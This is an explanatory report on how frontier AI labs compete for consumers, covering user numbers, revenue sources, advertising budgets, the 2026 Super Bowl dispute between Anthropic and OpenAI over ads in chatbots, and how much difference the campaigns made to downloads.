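# How AI developers compete for consumers, and what it does to safety claims and product decisions

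## Who competes for AI users, and how do they earn money from them?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chat product for the public. A person types or speaks a request, and a large language model, a program that has learned language patterns from an enormous body of text, generates a reply. OpenAI, based in San Francisco, created the mass market for these products when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its main rivals today are Gemini, from Google; Claude, from Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees; Muse, from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. All five companies are frontier labs, meaning they train AI models whose capabilities are at or near the best available.

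The labs compete for the same people through advertising, free versions, product features and public statements. Some of those statements are safety claims, which say that a product or the company behind it is safer, more honest or more trustworthy than it might be. The products are also safety-relevant, because their design affects the chance of harm to users or others. Examples include assistants that give health advice and chatbots that offer companionship. How a lab earns its money matters for both its safety claims and its products. A lab that sells advertising gains each time a user comes back, while one that sells mainly to businesses depends less on how much time consumers spend with its products.

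### Counting the users

Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, said on November 2, 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview. OpenAI had announced its first billion active users at the end of July, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

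Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). ChatGPT's billion is a weekly count, which is harder to reach because someone who opens an assistant once a month appears in every monthly count but only about one weekly count in four. ChatGPT's lead is therefore wider than the two totals suggest. Alphabet gave no figure for daily use.

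Meta reported a different kind of figure, the number of people who had set up accounts. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had done so for Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in August (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). An account is evidence that someone tried the product once. Meta has an unusual advantage in getting people to try it, because an average of 3.64 billion people use at least one of its apps each day.

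In *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*, the market-research firm Emarketer forecast that a far smaller share of American internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026 than would use either of the two leading assistants.

| Assistant | Latest figure | Period and place | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion users | Weekly, worldwide, late 2026 | OpenAI |
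| Gemini | Over 1 billion users | Monthly, worldwide, October 2026 | Alphabet |
| Muse | Over 10 million accounts | Opened since August 2026, US and Canada | Meta |
| ChatGPT | 30% of internet users | Weekly, US, forecast for 2026 | Emarketer |
| Gemini | 21.8% of internet users | Weekly, US, forecast for 2026 | Emarketer |
| Claude | 5.4% of internet users | Weekly, US, forecast for 2026 | Emarketer |

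Market share is harder to measure than user numbers because it depends on what is counted. The measurement company Comscore counts prompts, the requests people send. Between January and June 2026, ChatGPT's share of American prompts fell from 70% to 50%, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30% and Claude's from 2% to 11%. *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (Guaglione, 2026) puts the size of the opt-in panel at between 500,000 and 1 million people. Rijo noted that Comscore published no margins of error.

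Graphite, a search-marketing firm, estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of the 76 billion sessions (visits to a website or app) across six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). By that estimate, the other five combined had less than a quarter of ChatGPT's traffic, whereas Comscore estimated that Gemini alone had 60% as much traffic as ChatGPT.

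Some of the gap may come from counting sessions, since a visit with one quick question counts the same as a visit with thirty requests. Comscore found that in March 2026 people averaged 4.9 prompts per conversation on ChatGPT and 7.1 on Microsoft's Copilot, so Copilot looks almost half again as large relative to ChatGPT when measured by prompts instead of conversations. But the choice of unit can't explain a gap this wide. Emarketer's forecast is much closer to Comscore's figures, with Gemini at 73% of ChatGPT's weekly American users and Claude at 18%. For the United States, it is therefore safer to say that ChatGPT leads and Gemini is a serious second than to rely on any one percentage. Southern (2026) reports in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* that Graphite's updated study no longer compares the use of AI for search with the use of search engines,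 because that comparison had become unreliable.

### Where the money comes from

A lab can charge people a monthly subscription for stronger models and higher usage limits. It can also sell to businesses and developers, charging either by the seat or by the amount of text the model reads and writes. It can sell advertising, or draw on profits from a parent company's other businesses. The five labs combine these sources in very different proportions.

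OpenAI uses the first three and lacks the fourth. It took in $20 billion in 2025, and *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists its sources of revenue as subscriptions, metered access, shopping inside ChatGPT and, since early 2026, advertisements on the free and cheapest plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI said in December 2026 that more than 100 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users were paying, or about one in twelve. In February OpenAI had reported more than 50 million personal subscribers and 9 million paying business users out of 900 million users, or roughly one in fifteen, so the paying share seems to be growing slowly.

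Anthropic, by contrast, earned nothing from advertising in the first half of 2026. Its revenue of $16.286 billion, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier, came entirely from metered use and subscriptions, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the company's stock-market prospectus. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing Bloomberg, puts third-quarter revenue at another $16.8 billion. Emarketer reports that about 80% of the business comes from enterprise clients. If that proportion held through the first half, all other customers brought in a little over $3 billion. Large accounts matter a great deal to the company, with more than 11,900 organizations and heavy individual users each spending at least $100,000 over twelve months, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

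In June 2026, Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. That seems a little harsh, given that Comscore put Claude's share of prompts at 11% that month, but it fairly describes where Anthropic's income comes from. This matters when interpreting Anthropic's decision to stay out of advertising, because a lab with relatively few free users gives up less revenue by not showing them ads.

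Google's search revenue allows it to be patient about making money from AI. Alphabet's revenue from search and related services was $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is more than three times what OpenAI earned in all of 2025. Google also sells AI to businesses through its cloud division, whose revenue doubled in a year to $30.71 billion. Rijo found no figure in Alphabet's results for the Gemini app's revenue or paying subscribers, so it is unknown how much the app earns. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has described Google's approach to AI in search as building the experience first, "followed by monetization".

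Meta is in a similar position. It had revenue of $64.60 billion in the same quarter, nearly all from advertising on its social networks, and can give Muse away for as long as Zuckerberg thinks it worthwhile. xAI is part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* compares that with the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised in November. xAI sells subscriptions to Grok and also rents out computing power. Its best-known computing customer is its competitor Anthropic, which pays xAI $1.25 billion a month under a reported contract described in Augment's investor newsletter *Anthropic's S-1*.

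AI companies have enough commercial ties that they can't be treated simply as five rivals competing for the same users. Google owns part of Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power and resells Claude to its own cloud customers. When a business switches from Gemini to Claude, Google loses a sale but gets some of the money back.

### Why labs serve people who do not pay

Each reply from an assistant requires running the model on expensive chips, so the developer's costs rise with every question. Social networks and search engines also spend money on each visit, but so little that advertising has long covered it many times over. Advertising covers an assistant's costs less easily. OpenAI's computing in 2025 cost an estimated $9 billion or more, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, or about $11 for each of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had that October. The average free user presumably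 cost well below that, since the same machines also trained new models and served subscribers and developers. Even at a few dollars each, several hundred million users are a large expense for a company with no other business to support it.

Pichai said that Google cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% over 2025, according to Business Chief's *How CEO Sundar Pichai Is Strengthening Google Around AI*. Google still removed two of the three Gemini models from free accounts on October 9, 2026, leaving only the smallest, Flash-Lite. Google gave no reason. The obvious guess is that it wanted to save money, but it may also have wanted to encourage people to buy a paid plan.

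Labs accept the expense of serving free users because those users can become valuable later. Some subscribe. Others see advertisements, which is how OpenAI seeks to earn money from the eleven in twelve users who do not pay. People also bring their habits to work, where more than 60% of American AI users say they use the tools, according to MediaPost, so a free user at home may help a lab win a company-wide contract. Labs can also use conversations to improve their models, where their privacy terms allow it. And an assistant that people consult before buying things is in the same position that made Google rich. None of these returns is certain, and most depend on the user staying.

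### Staying, sampling and leaving

The labs want high engagement and high retention. Engagement is how often, how long and how regularly people use a product. Retention is the share of new users who still use it after a set time. A product can have high engagement but poor retention if a few people use it all day while most new users stop within a week.

Users can easily switch AI assistants. A rival is free to try, opens in a browser tab and takes the same plain-English requests. Some users stay because they have a paid subscription, an archive of old conversations, an assistant that has stored details about their job and family, or an app that came with their phone. These ties are weaker than those of a social network, where a person who leaves loses touch with friends.

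Comscore's figures show that the market moves fast. ChatGPT's share of prompts fell from 70% to 50% between January and June, a drop that would be remarkable for a search engine. Smriti Sharma, Comscore's chief analytics officer, told Guaglione that total use was growing and that people were spreading their prompts over more assistants. If total prompts had grown by 40% over those months, ChatGPT's share would have fallen this much even if it received as many prompts as before.

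Claude's traffic over the same months shows that a surge in use may not last. Keys (2026), in *Comscore*, reports that Claude had 1.1 million conversations on American desktop computers in October 2025, nearly 40 million in April 2026 and 22.3 million in June, a fall of more than 40% from the April peak. Part of the drop may be seasonal, since Gemini also slowed in early summer, but some of the people who arrived in spring were evidently just trying Claude out. Its June traffic was still about twenty times its October level.

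There are also signs of loyalty. MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* (2026), a commentary from September, describes many consumers as settling into routines with a preferred chatbot. Both accounts can be true, either of different people or of one person who has a favorite but also uses others. Finding out which is more common would require following the same new users for months to see who stays. Shares of prompts and total conversations can't show this, because they combine loyal users with newcomers and people who are leaving.

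### What a buyer cannot see

Users can easily punish an unsafe assistant by switching to another, but they first have to notice that it is unsafe. Economists distinguish goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a chair before paying for it and a meal after eating it. A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after using it.

Car repair is the usual example. A mechanic tells a driver that the brake pads are worn out and charges for new ones. The car stops properly afterward, but it also did the day before, so the driver can't tell whether the old pads would have lasted another week or another two years.

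Users can easily judge much of what an assistant does, such as whether it answers quickly, has a pleasant tone and writes code that runs. Safety is harder to judge. Suppose someone describes a symptom and the assistant says it is nothing to worry about. If the symptom passes, the advice looks good, even if it was reckless. If the illness turns out to be serious months later, the person may never connect it with the conversation.

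Customers have more trouble detecting a problem when it is rare. If an assistant gave dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000, a person who had five conversations a day would encounter it about once in 55 years. With a rival ten times as dangerous, the wait would still be more than five years, so neither customer could tell the two products apart from experience. Yet at ChatGPT's scale, which Graphite estimates at 61 billion sessions a month, the lower rate would mean some 600,000 bad conversations every month. The lab could find them in its records, but customers see only their own conversations. Long experience also helps less than it would with a mechanic, since a lab can change the model behind a familiar name overnight, as Google did for its free users in October.

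Emarketer's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* covers a survey in which consumers named ChatGPT and Gemini as the two most accurate assistants, followed by Claude. Emarketer's forecast ranks the three in the same order by popularity. People may recognize accuracy and choose accordingly, but the rankings would also match if people gave the highest marks to whichever assistant they already used.

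## How do AI labs advertise to the public, and what do they spend?

People who can't judge an AI assistant's safety by using it have to rely partly on what its developer tells them. At first, OpenAI and Anthropic did little paid advertising. ChatGPT spread through news coverage and word of mouth, and OpenAI didn't run its first television commercial until the Super Bowl in February 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promoted AI products during the 2026 Super Bowl.

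### The channels

The Super Bowl draws more than 120 million American viewers, and in 2026 NBC charged advertisers about $8 million on average for thirty seconds. Anthropic bought time that year for the first time, spending millions of dollars on a set of satirical spots, according to *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026). Such commercials also circulate online, often before the broadcast. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's spots before the game, and press coverage of the quarrel gave Anthropic a good deal of free publicity.

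Billboards reach fewer people but let a company choose the neighborhood. In May 2025 Anthropic put up billboards around San Francisco, where many software engineers and founders choose AI tools for their companies as well as for themselves. The billboards carried the slogans "AI that you can trust" and "The one without all the drama." Many people read the second as a dig at OpenAI, whose board had fired Altman in November 2023 and rehired him within days.

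Anthropic's first brand campaign, *Keep Thinking*, began in September 2025 and used streaming services, newspapers, podcasts and paid online creators. OpenAI had started its own podcast that June, with Altman as the first guest. Recommendations from familiar hosts appeal to advertisers in large part because they can feel more like a friend's advice than a commercial.

Some AI labs give students free subscriptions. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI gave American and Canadian college students its $20-a-month plan free through final exams, and in August Google offered students in several countries a free year of its paid plan. The cost of such an offer is mostly computing and lost subscription fees, so it may never appear in an advertising budget.

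Executives' social media posts cost even less. Elon Musk promotes Grok on X, which he owns, and at Grok 4's launch there in July 2025 he described the model as better than PhD level in every subject. Altman also uses X to announce products and answer critics. Journalists quote these posts widely, and an executive can publish one in minutes, without the script meetings and legal review that a television commercial normally requires.

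### Anthropic's $3.17 billion

Anthropic's stock-market prospectus contains the most detailed public figures on what a lab spends to sell its products. The company's costs for "sales, marketing and partnerships" rose from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of the 2026 total went to channel partners, the companies that bring Claude to customers or sell it on Anthropic's behalf, rather than to advertising, according to prospectus passages quoted in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026).

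Fees to channel partners accounted for $2.7 billion of the increase, and marketing and advertising for $273 million. Channel fees resemble the share of a sale that an app store keeps, so they grow with sales whether or not buyers have seen an advertisement. Marketing-Interactive's *Anthropic reveals US$273 million surge in marketing and advertising costs* attributes the smaller rise to heavier media spending around product launches.

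The $273 million is also an increase, so the total must be at least that large. The whole category came to only $120 million in the first half of 2025. Even if all of that went to marketing and advertising, the 2026 total would be $393 million. Anthropic therefore spent between $273 million and $393 million on marketing and advertising in six months, which is roughly a tenth of the $3.17 billion and about 2% of its revenue. Super Bowl advertising accounts for only a small part of this, since $273 million would have bought 17 minutes of the broadcast at NBC's average price.

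Anthropic's marketing and advertising costs rose by $170 million in 2025. The entire expense category that includes them was $43 million in 2024, so Anthropic spent between $170 million and $213 million on marketing and advertising in 2025. It spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

It is less clear who received the channel fees. Haranas gives the example of Caylent, a consulting firm that helps businesses install Claude, and notes that the $3.17 billion excludes Anthropic's spending on cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, written before the prospectus was public, describes a different arrangement. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic counts the full bill as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as a sales and marketing cost.

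Both accounts may be right. Anthropic separately reports what it pays cloud companies for computing, and its computing and infrastructure costs were $8.95 billion in the half. But the channel fees could still include the cut that those companies keep for reselling Claude. This is likely because the fees are much larger than the initial 2026 budget of $100 million for Anthropic's program to train and certify consulting partners. If so, much of what looks like marketing money went to Google and other companies that compete with Anthropic.

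Anthropic expects the category to keep growing. *Orçamento publicitário da Anthropic dispara pré-IPO* (2026), from the Brazilian advertising publication Meio & Mensagem, cites projections that the company will spend more than $1 billion on advertising by the end of the year. That estimate is high, since Anthropic would have to spend at least $607 million in the second half to reach it, more than one and a half times the most it could have spent in the first.

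Even a billion dollars spent on advertising would be small beside the cost of computing. Anthropic lost $567 million from operations in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of nearly $17 billion. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

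### What the other labs spend

OpenAI has published no comparable breakdown. It spent close to $6 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. That is more than five times the $1.11 billion it spent in 2024, according to financial statements described in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

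OpenAI's sales and marketing expense includes $527 million paid to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*. This category usually also includes the pay of sales staff, and how much of the rest went to advertising is unknown. Stan puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13 billion, while DeepLearning.AI's *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports $20 billion. The higher figure is probably the annual rate OpenAI had reached by the end of the year, and the lower one is the better measure of what it took in.

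Alphabet and Meta publish company-wide totals for advertising spending in their annual reports. These cover everything from phones and cloud computing to Instagram, and neither company lists the cost of promoting its assistant separately. Both can also advertise an assistant on their own services, where the main cost is the revenue lost by not selling the space to another advertiser.

| Company and period | Sales and marketing costs | Revenue | Costs as a share of revenue | Basis |
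|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $43 million | $386 million | 11% | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $568 million | $4.585 billion | 12% | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $3.17 billion | $16.286 billion | 19% | Prospectus |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.11 billion | $3.7 billion | 30% | Press report of company accounts |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Close to $6 billion | $13 billion | About 46% | Press report of company accounts |
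| Alphabet, 2024 | $27.8 billion | $350 billion | 8% | Annual report, all products |
| Meta, 2024 | $11.3 billion | $164.5 billion | 7% | Annual report, all products |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because companies include different costs in this category. Still, OpenAI's costs in 2025 were more than ten times Anthropic's, a gap too large for accounting differences alone to explain. OpenAI had far more users, most of whom paid nothing.

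### The Super Bowl dispute

On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Anthropic made this the subject of its Super Bowl campaign three weeks later. The spots, which did not name OpenAI, were titled "Deception," "Betrayal," "Treachery" and "Violation," and ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

Each spot used a human actor to play a chatbot. In one, a man asks a woman who resembles a therapist how he can communicate better with his mother. She begins with sensible advice, then recommends a dating site where he can meet older women. In another, a slim man exercising outdoors asks a muscular stranger how to get a six-pack quickly. The stranger asks for some personal details, then tries to sell him insoles that will make him look taller. In both scenes, the actor playing the chatbot pitches a fictional product in the middle of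 the answer, in the same helpful voice, and the customer looks baffled.

OpenAI's own commercial was more earnest, promoting Codex, a tool that writes software, with the message that anyone can build things with AI. Google's ad showed a mother and her young son using Gemini to picture how the empty rooms of their new house might look. Neither company used its ad to respond to Anthropic.

Altman responded on X before the game, calling the spots "funny" but "clearly dishonest." He accused Anthropic of using a "deceptive" ad to attack deceptive ads that did not exist. He argued that OpenAI's principles ruled out what the spots depicted and that its users would reject such ads anyway. He added that "Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people," whereas OpenAI wanted to reach billions who couldn't pay for a subscription.

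Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said on *Good Morning America* that the campaign was not about OpenAI or "any other company other than us." In a blog post, Anthropic called its refusal to carry ads a "principled decision" and argued that people's conversations with an assistant are often too personal to use for advertising.

As the game approached, a made-up news story on a website designed to look like the trade publication Ad Age claimed that OpenAI had changed its commercial at the last minute. Kate Rouch, OpenAI's chief marketing officer, had to say publicly that the headline and the entire site were fake. The technology show TBPN made a parody website called Claude With Ads. Goldman reports that during the game, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reposted an employee's complaint about Anthropic's negativity and called it "a fundamental difference in our respective outlooks on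 AI."

### Were the spots deceptive?

OpenAI began showing ads to some American users on February 9, the day after the game, so readers can compare the joke with the actual ads.

| Feature | Anthropic's spots | ChatGPT's ads at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Position | In the middle of the advice | In a box below the answer |
| Label | None | Marked as sponsored |
| Speaker | The assistant itself | The advertiser |
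| Effect on the advice | The advice turns into a sales pitch | None, according to OpenAI |
| Link to the conversation | The pitch exploits a personal question | OpenAI can match the ad to the topic |

Altman was right about the format. OpenAI had promised answer independence, under which advertisers' payments would not change what ChatGPT tells people, and had described the labelled boxes in its January announcement. Anthropic could therefore have known that its ads showed something OpenAI had said it would not do. The difference matters to users because a labelled box is much easier to ignore than a sales pitch hidden in advice they asked for.

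"Clearly dishonest" is stronger than the comparison supports. Viewers could tell that the scenes were satire, and the closing line was accurate. Ads did come to ChatGPT, and Rijo found no advertising business in Anthropic's prospectus eight months later. The spots also raised the concern that a company may earn money from what people reveal when they ask for help, which applies to labelled boxes too. But almost nobody watching had seen an ad in ChatGPT, so some viewers could easily have concluded that paid messages would be mixed into the answers.

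Amodei's defense is hard to accept because the closing line contrasts Claude with other AI products, and OpenAI had just announced the most prominent plan to put ads in an AI product.

Altman's description of Claude as a product for "rich people" was misleading too. Claude had a free version, and its basic paid plan cost about $20 a month, the same as ChatGPT's standard one. OpenAI did offer a cheaper plan and served far more people who paid nothing, so the two companies reached different users, but Altman exaggerated the difference.

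### What the campaigns promise and leave out

OpenAI's early advertising emphasized grand technological achievement. Its 2025 Super Bowl commercial used animated dots to tell a history of inventions, from fire to the moon landing, and presented AI as the next one. By September 2025, OpenAI had turned to ordinary life. Its first large campaign for ChatGPT included a man who wants to cook dinner for a date without seeming too keen, and another who is trying to do a pull-up. These stories emphasize ease, with a person using a few lines of ChatGPT's advice to do something pleasant. The Codex commercial five months later returned to technological achievement, this time with the viewer as the inventor.

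Google has tended to advertise Gemini as a source of help and creativity for families. In its 2025 Super Bowl commercial, a father practices for a job interview by talking to Gemini, drawing on his years of raising a daughter. The 2026 ad about the new house shows Gemini's image tools, also in a family setting. Anthropic presented Claude as a partner for people with difficult problems in *Keep Thinking*, and used its billboards and Super Bowl ads to ask for trust. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released new campaigns within days of each other and again took different approaches, according to Meio & Mensagem's *OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026).

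The assistant almost never makes a mistake in these stories. All three companies have displayed a short notice near the text box in their products, warning that the assistant can be wrong and that users should check its answers. Commercials usually put such a warning in small print, if they include it at all. Advertisers normally leave out their products' failures, and viewers don't expect a car commercial to show a breakdown, but a wrong answer is much harder to notice than a breakdown.

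One of Google's regional commercials for the 2025 Super Bowl showed Gemini writing a product description for a Wisconsin cheese seller, including the claim that Gouda makes up 50% to 60% of the world's cheese consumption. After a blogger pointed out that this was wrong, a Google executive replied that Gemini had not invented the figure, since several websites carried it. Google then edited the commercial to remove it. The executive's explanation may well be true, but it doesn't help a user much, because the claim is false either way. The error got through even though the people who made the commercial had every reason to check the text.

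The Codex message that anyone can build software leaves out a different kind of mistake, the hidden fault. The message is most likely to excite people who can't program, and they are the least able to find such faults. They can see whether an app opens and its buttons work, but not whether it leaves customers' passwords exposed.

Musk's claim that Grok 4 was "better than PhD level in every subject" was bolder than anything in these commercials. But he also acknowledged at the launch that the model could sometimes lack common sense, a kind of limitation that a rival probably would not have mentioned in a television commercial. The claim is still sweeping for a model with that problem.

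Anthropic's advertising has mentioned risk more directly, but its Super Bowl spots dealt with risks from other companies' business models, not with Claude's own errors. The claim "AI that you can trust" is vaguer. It could mean that Claude's answers are accurate, that Anthropic protects private data, or that the company will behave responsibly as its models become more powerful, which makes it difficult to prove false. Anthropic's "hard questions" campaign, however, focuses on caution itself.

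Investors get a fuller account than consumers do. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal structure as consistent with a commitment to AI safety and responsibility, which is close to the message on its billboards. But a prospectus must also describe risks. Rijo reports that in its November amendment, Anthropic disclosed that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." The definition comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for adding safeguards as its models become more capable. The billboards ask consumers for trust without including that warning.

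## Did the campaigns win users?

Claude gained users around the 2026 Super Bowl, and Anthropic's commercials probably brought in some of them, but nobody outside the company can say how many. Measuring a campaign's incremental effect means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Analysts can estimate what happened from app downloads and website visits, but they have to infer the rest, and their answers for the same commercial differ enormously.

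Anthropic's earlier campaigns had no visible effect on phone downloads. Claude's app drew about 1.2 million downloads a month through most of 2025, according to *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off*, Ariel's post for Appfigures, a company that estimates app downloads and revenue. Anthropic put up its San Francisco billboards and began *Keep Thinking* that year. Flat phone downloads are only weak evidence that those campaigns failed, because software engineers, the most likely audience for the billboards, often use Claude on a computer.

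### The Super Bowl figures

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the French bank BNP Paribas, which looked at daily active users, the number of people who use a product each day. Claude's daily users rose 11% after the Super Bowl, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4% for Gemini, according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad*. Visits to Claude's website rose 6.5%.

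These percentages circulated without baseline dates. The game was on a Sunday, and people use work tools more on Mondays, so a comparison with the weekend would show a rise even if nobody had seen the commercial. The smaller rises at ChatGPT and Gemini are some evidence that this effect doesn't explain the whole increase, but only if people split their use between work and leisure in the same way on all three.

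The percentages also don't show how much the companies differ in size. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times Claude's in early March, according to data from the app-measurement firm Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). If the ratio was similar in February, ChatGPT's 2.7% increase added about fifteen times as many people as Claude's 11% increase. OpenAI's commercial may have contributed little to ChatGPT's increase, since it promoted Codex.

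Claude averaged an estimated 49,200 US downloads a day from Sunday to Tuesday, up 32% from 37,400 over the preceding three days, according to Appfigures data reported in ContentGrip's *Claude’s no-ads message goes viral after Super Bowl jab at ChatGPT*. Claude also climbed from 41st to 7th in the US App Store. That climb sounds more dramatic than the rise in downloads because a chart position also depends on how many downloads the neighboring apps get.

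Appfigures later published a much larger figure, reporting that Claude's downloads in the week of the game were 211% higher than in mid-January. Both figures can be correct, because they cover different periods and apparently different places.

| Measure | Baseline | Compared with | Change | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's daily active users | No dates published | After the game | +11% | BNP Paribas |
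| ChatGPT's daily active users | No dates published | After the game | +2.7% | BNP Paribas |
| Gemini's daily active users | No dates published | After the game | +1.4% | BNP Paribas |
| Claude's US downloads | 37,400 a day, February 5–7 | 49,200 a day, February 8–10 | +32% | Appfigures |
| Claude's downloads, apparently worldwide | About 63,000 a day, January 12–18 | About 196,000 a day, February 8–14 | +211% | Appfigures |

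The short baseline starts on February 5, after Anthropic had released its spots online and Altman had attacked them. Ariel put downloads at 116,000 a day in early February, when Anthropic was teasing the campaign, already 84% above the mid-January level. The short baseline therefore treats people who had already responded to the campaign as users Claude would have gained without it. Starting in mid-January avoids that mistake but credits the commercial with the effects of everything else that happened to Claude over the next three weeks.

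The location of the new downloads is another reason for doubt. Worldwide downloads rose by about 133,000 a day between the two weeks in Ariel's comparison, while Appfigures' estimate for the United States after the game was only 49,200 a day in total. If American downloads stayed near that level for the rest of the week, more than three-fifths of the increase came from other countries, even if Claude had no American downloads in January. Some people abroad watched the ads online, but few saw the broadcast that Anthropic paid for.

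### What did each download cost?

At NBC's average price of $8 million, the 36,000 extra American downloads cost about $222 each. ChatGPT had an estimated 56 million downloads worldwide in January, or 36,000 about every half hour.

At $222 per new user, the commercial looks like a poor way to find customers. If the new users subscribed at the same rate as ChatGPT's users, one in twelve, each subscriber would have cost more than $2,600, or eleven years of payments at $20 a month.

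But the estimate leaves out much of what Anthropic may have gained. It doesn't count people who signed up on the website, downloaded the app after Tuesday, or had already downloaded it because of the online clips. It also excludes any contract that came about because an engineer saw the spot and later persuaded an employer to buy Claude, and one such contract could be worth more than thousands of personal subscriptions. Downloads kept climbing after the three days ended, and Ariel's estimates peaked at 225,000 on February 17.

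Other omissions make the commercial look better than it was. Some of the 36,000 would have downloaded Claude anyway, that week or a little later, and some already used it on a computer. The assumed price could also be too low. System1, a company that tests commercials on consumers, puts the top price of a Super Bowl ad at $10 million in *The Best Branding Lessons from Super Bowl LX Ads*. ContentGrip counts two Anthropic ads, and two slots at the average price would double the cost per download to $444, excluding production costs.

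Measured against the mid-January baseline, the campaign brought an extra 133,000 downloads a day, or about 930,000 over a week. At that rate, the $8 million works out to less than $9 per download. The estimated cost per download is therefore either $9 or $222, depending on which week and which countries the analyst chooses.

### What else was happening to Claude

Claude was growing before the campaign began. According to a newsletter from the law firm Cravath (2026), Anthropic reported record growth in January for Claude Code, its tool for writing software, but did not share the data. Anthropic also released a new model, Opus 4.6, days before the game. A programmer who downloaded Claude that week might have come for the new model without having seen the commercial.

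ChatGPT's users had other reasons to try a rival around the time the spots appeared. Pulsar's *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, an analysis of online conversation by a company that sells such analyses, noted that a major outage had frustrated them. OpenAI also began showing ads the day after the game, and some people who disliked the ads would have tried a rival without seeing Anthropic's commercial. The commercial may still have influenced which rival they tried, in which case its effect can't be neatly separated from that of OpenAI's ads.

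Press coverage is a slightly different problem, since the campaign caused much of it. People who came because of the quarrel with Altman should count in judging Anthropic's decision to make the spots. But any of them who would have read about the quarrel without a broadcast should be left out in judging whether television time is worth $8 million.

Ariel argued that the surge was "entirely Claude's" because rival apps did no better that week than in mid-January. ChatGPT's downloads were down 2%, Gemini's 12%, Grok's 15% and Perplexity's 18%, while DeepSeek's were flat. This is good evidence against a general rush to AI apps. But it doesn't show how much of the surge came from the commercial rather than Opus 4.6 or Claude Code, because all three were specific to Claude.

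EDO, a company that measures responses to television advertising, avoided most of these problems by counting searches and website visits immediately after each commercial aired. A model released days earlier can't easily explain a burst of searches that starts when a commercial ends. The commercials for Claude and Codex both drew a larger response than the median Super Bowl ad, according to EDO's *Ai.com, Universal Pictures, and Lay’s Win Most Engaging Super Bowl LX Ads* (2026). The ad for ai.com ranked first, with 9.1 times the median response. So Anthropic's commercial did make people look Claude up, but searches don't show how many people became users, and EDO's release gave no exact score for Claude.

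The evidence from social media is weaker. Marketing Brew's *About that AI Bowl* (2026) cites a count by the analytics firm PeakMetrics of about 69,000 mentions of Claude on X and 151,000 of ChatGPT. Claude's total is high given its much smaller audience. PeakMetrics found the same mix of sentiment for both, roughly 15% positive and 3.5% negative. Pulsar found that opinion had moved sharply toward Claude, with the positive share of comments about trust rising from 12.8% to 45.5% while ChatGPT's fell from 25.3% to 16.7%. The firms classify posts differently, so there is little reason to prefer either result. Pulsar also found that nearly two-thirds of the people discussing Claude after the launch were from a technology and business audience, and that the campaign had drawn no new kinds of people into the conversation. The broadcast reached 125 million viewers, so this is a disappointing result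 if posts indicate who signed up.

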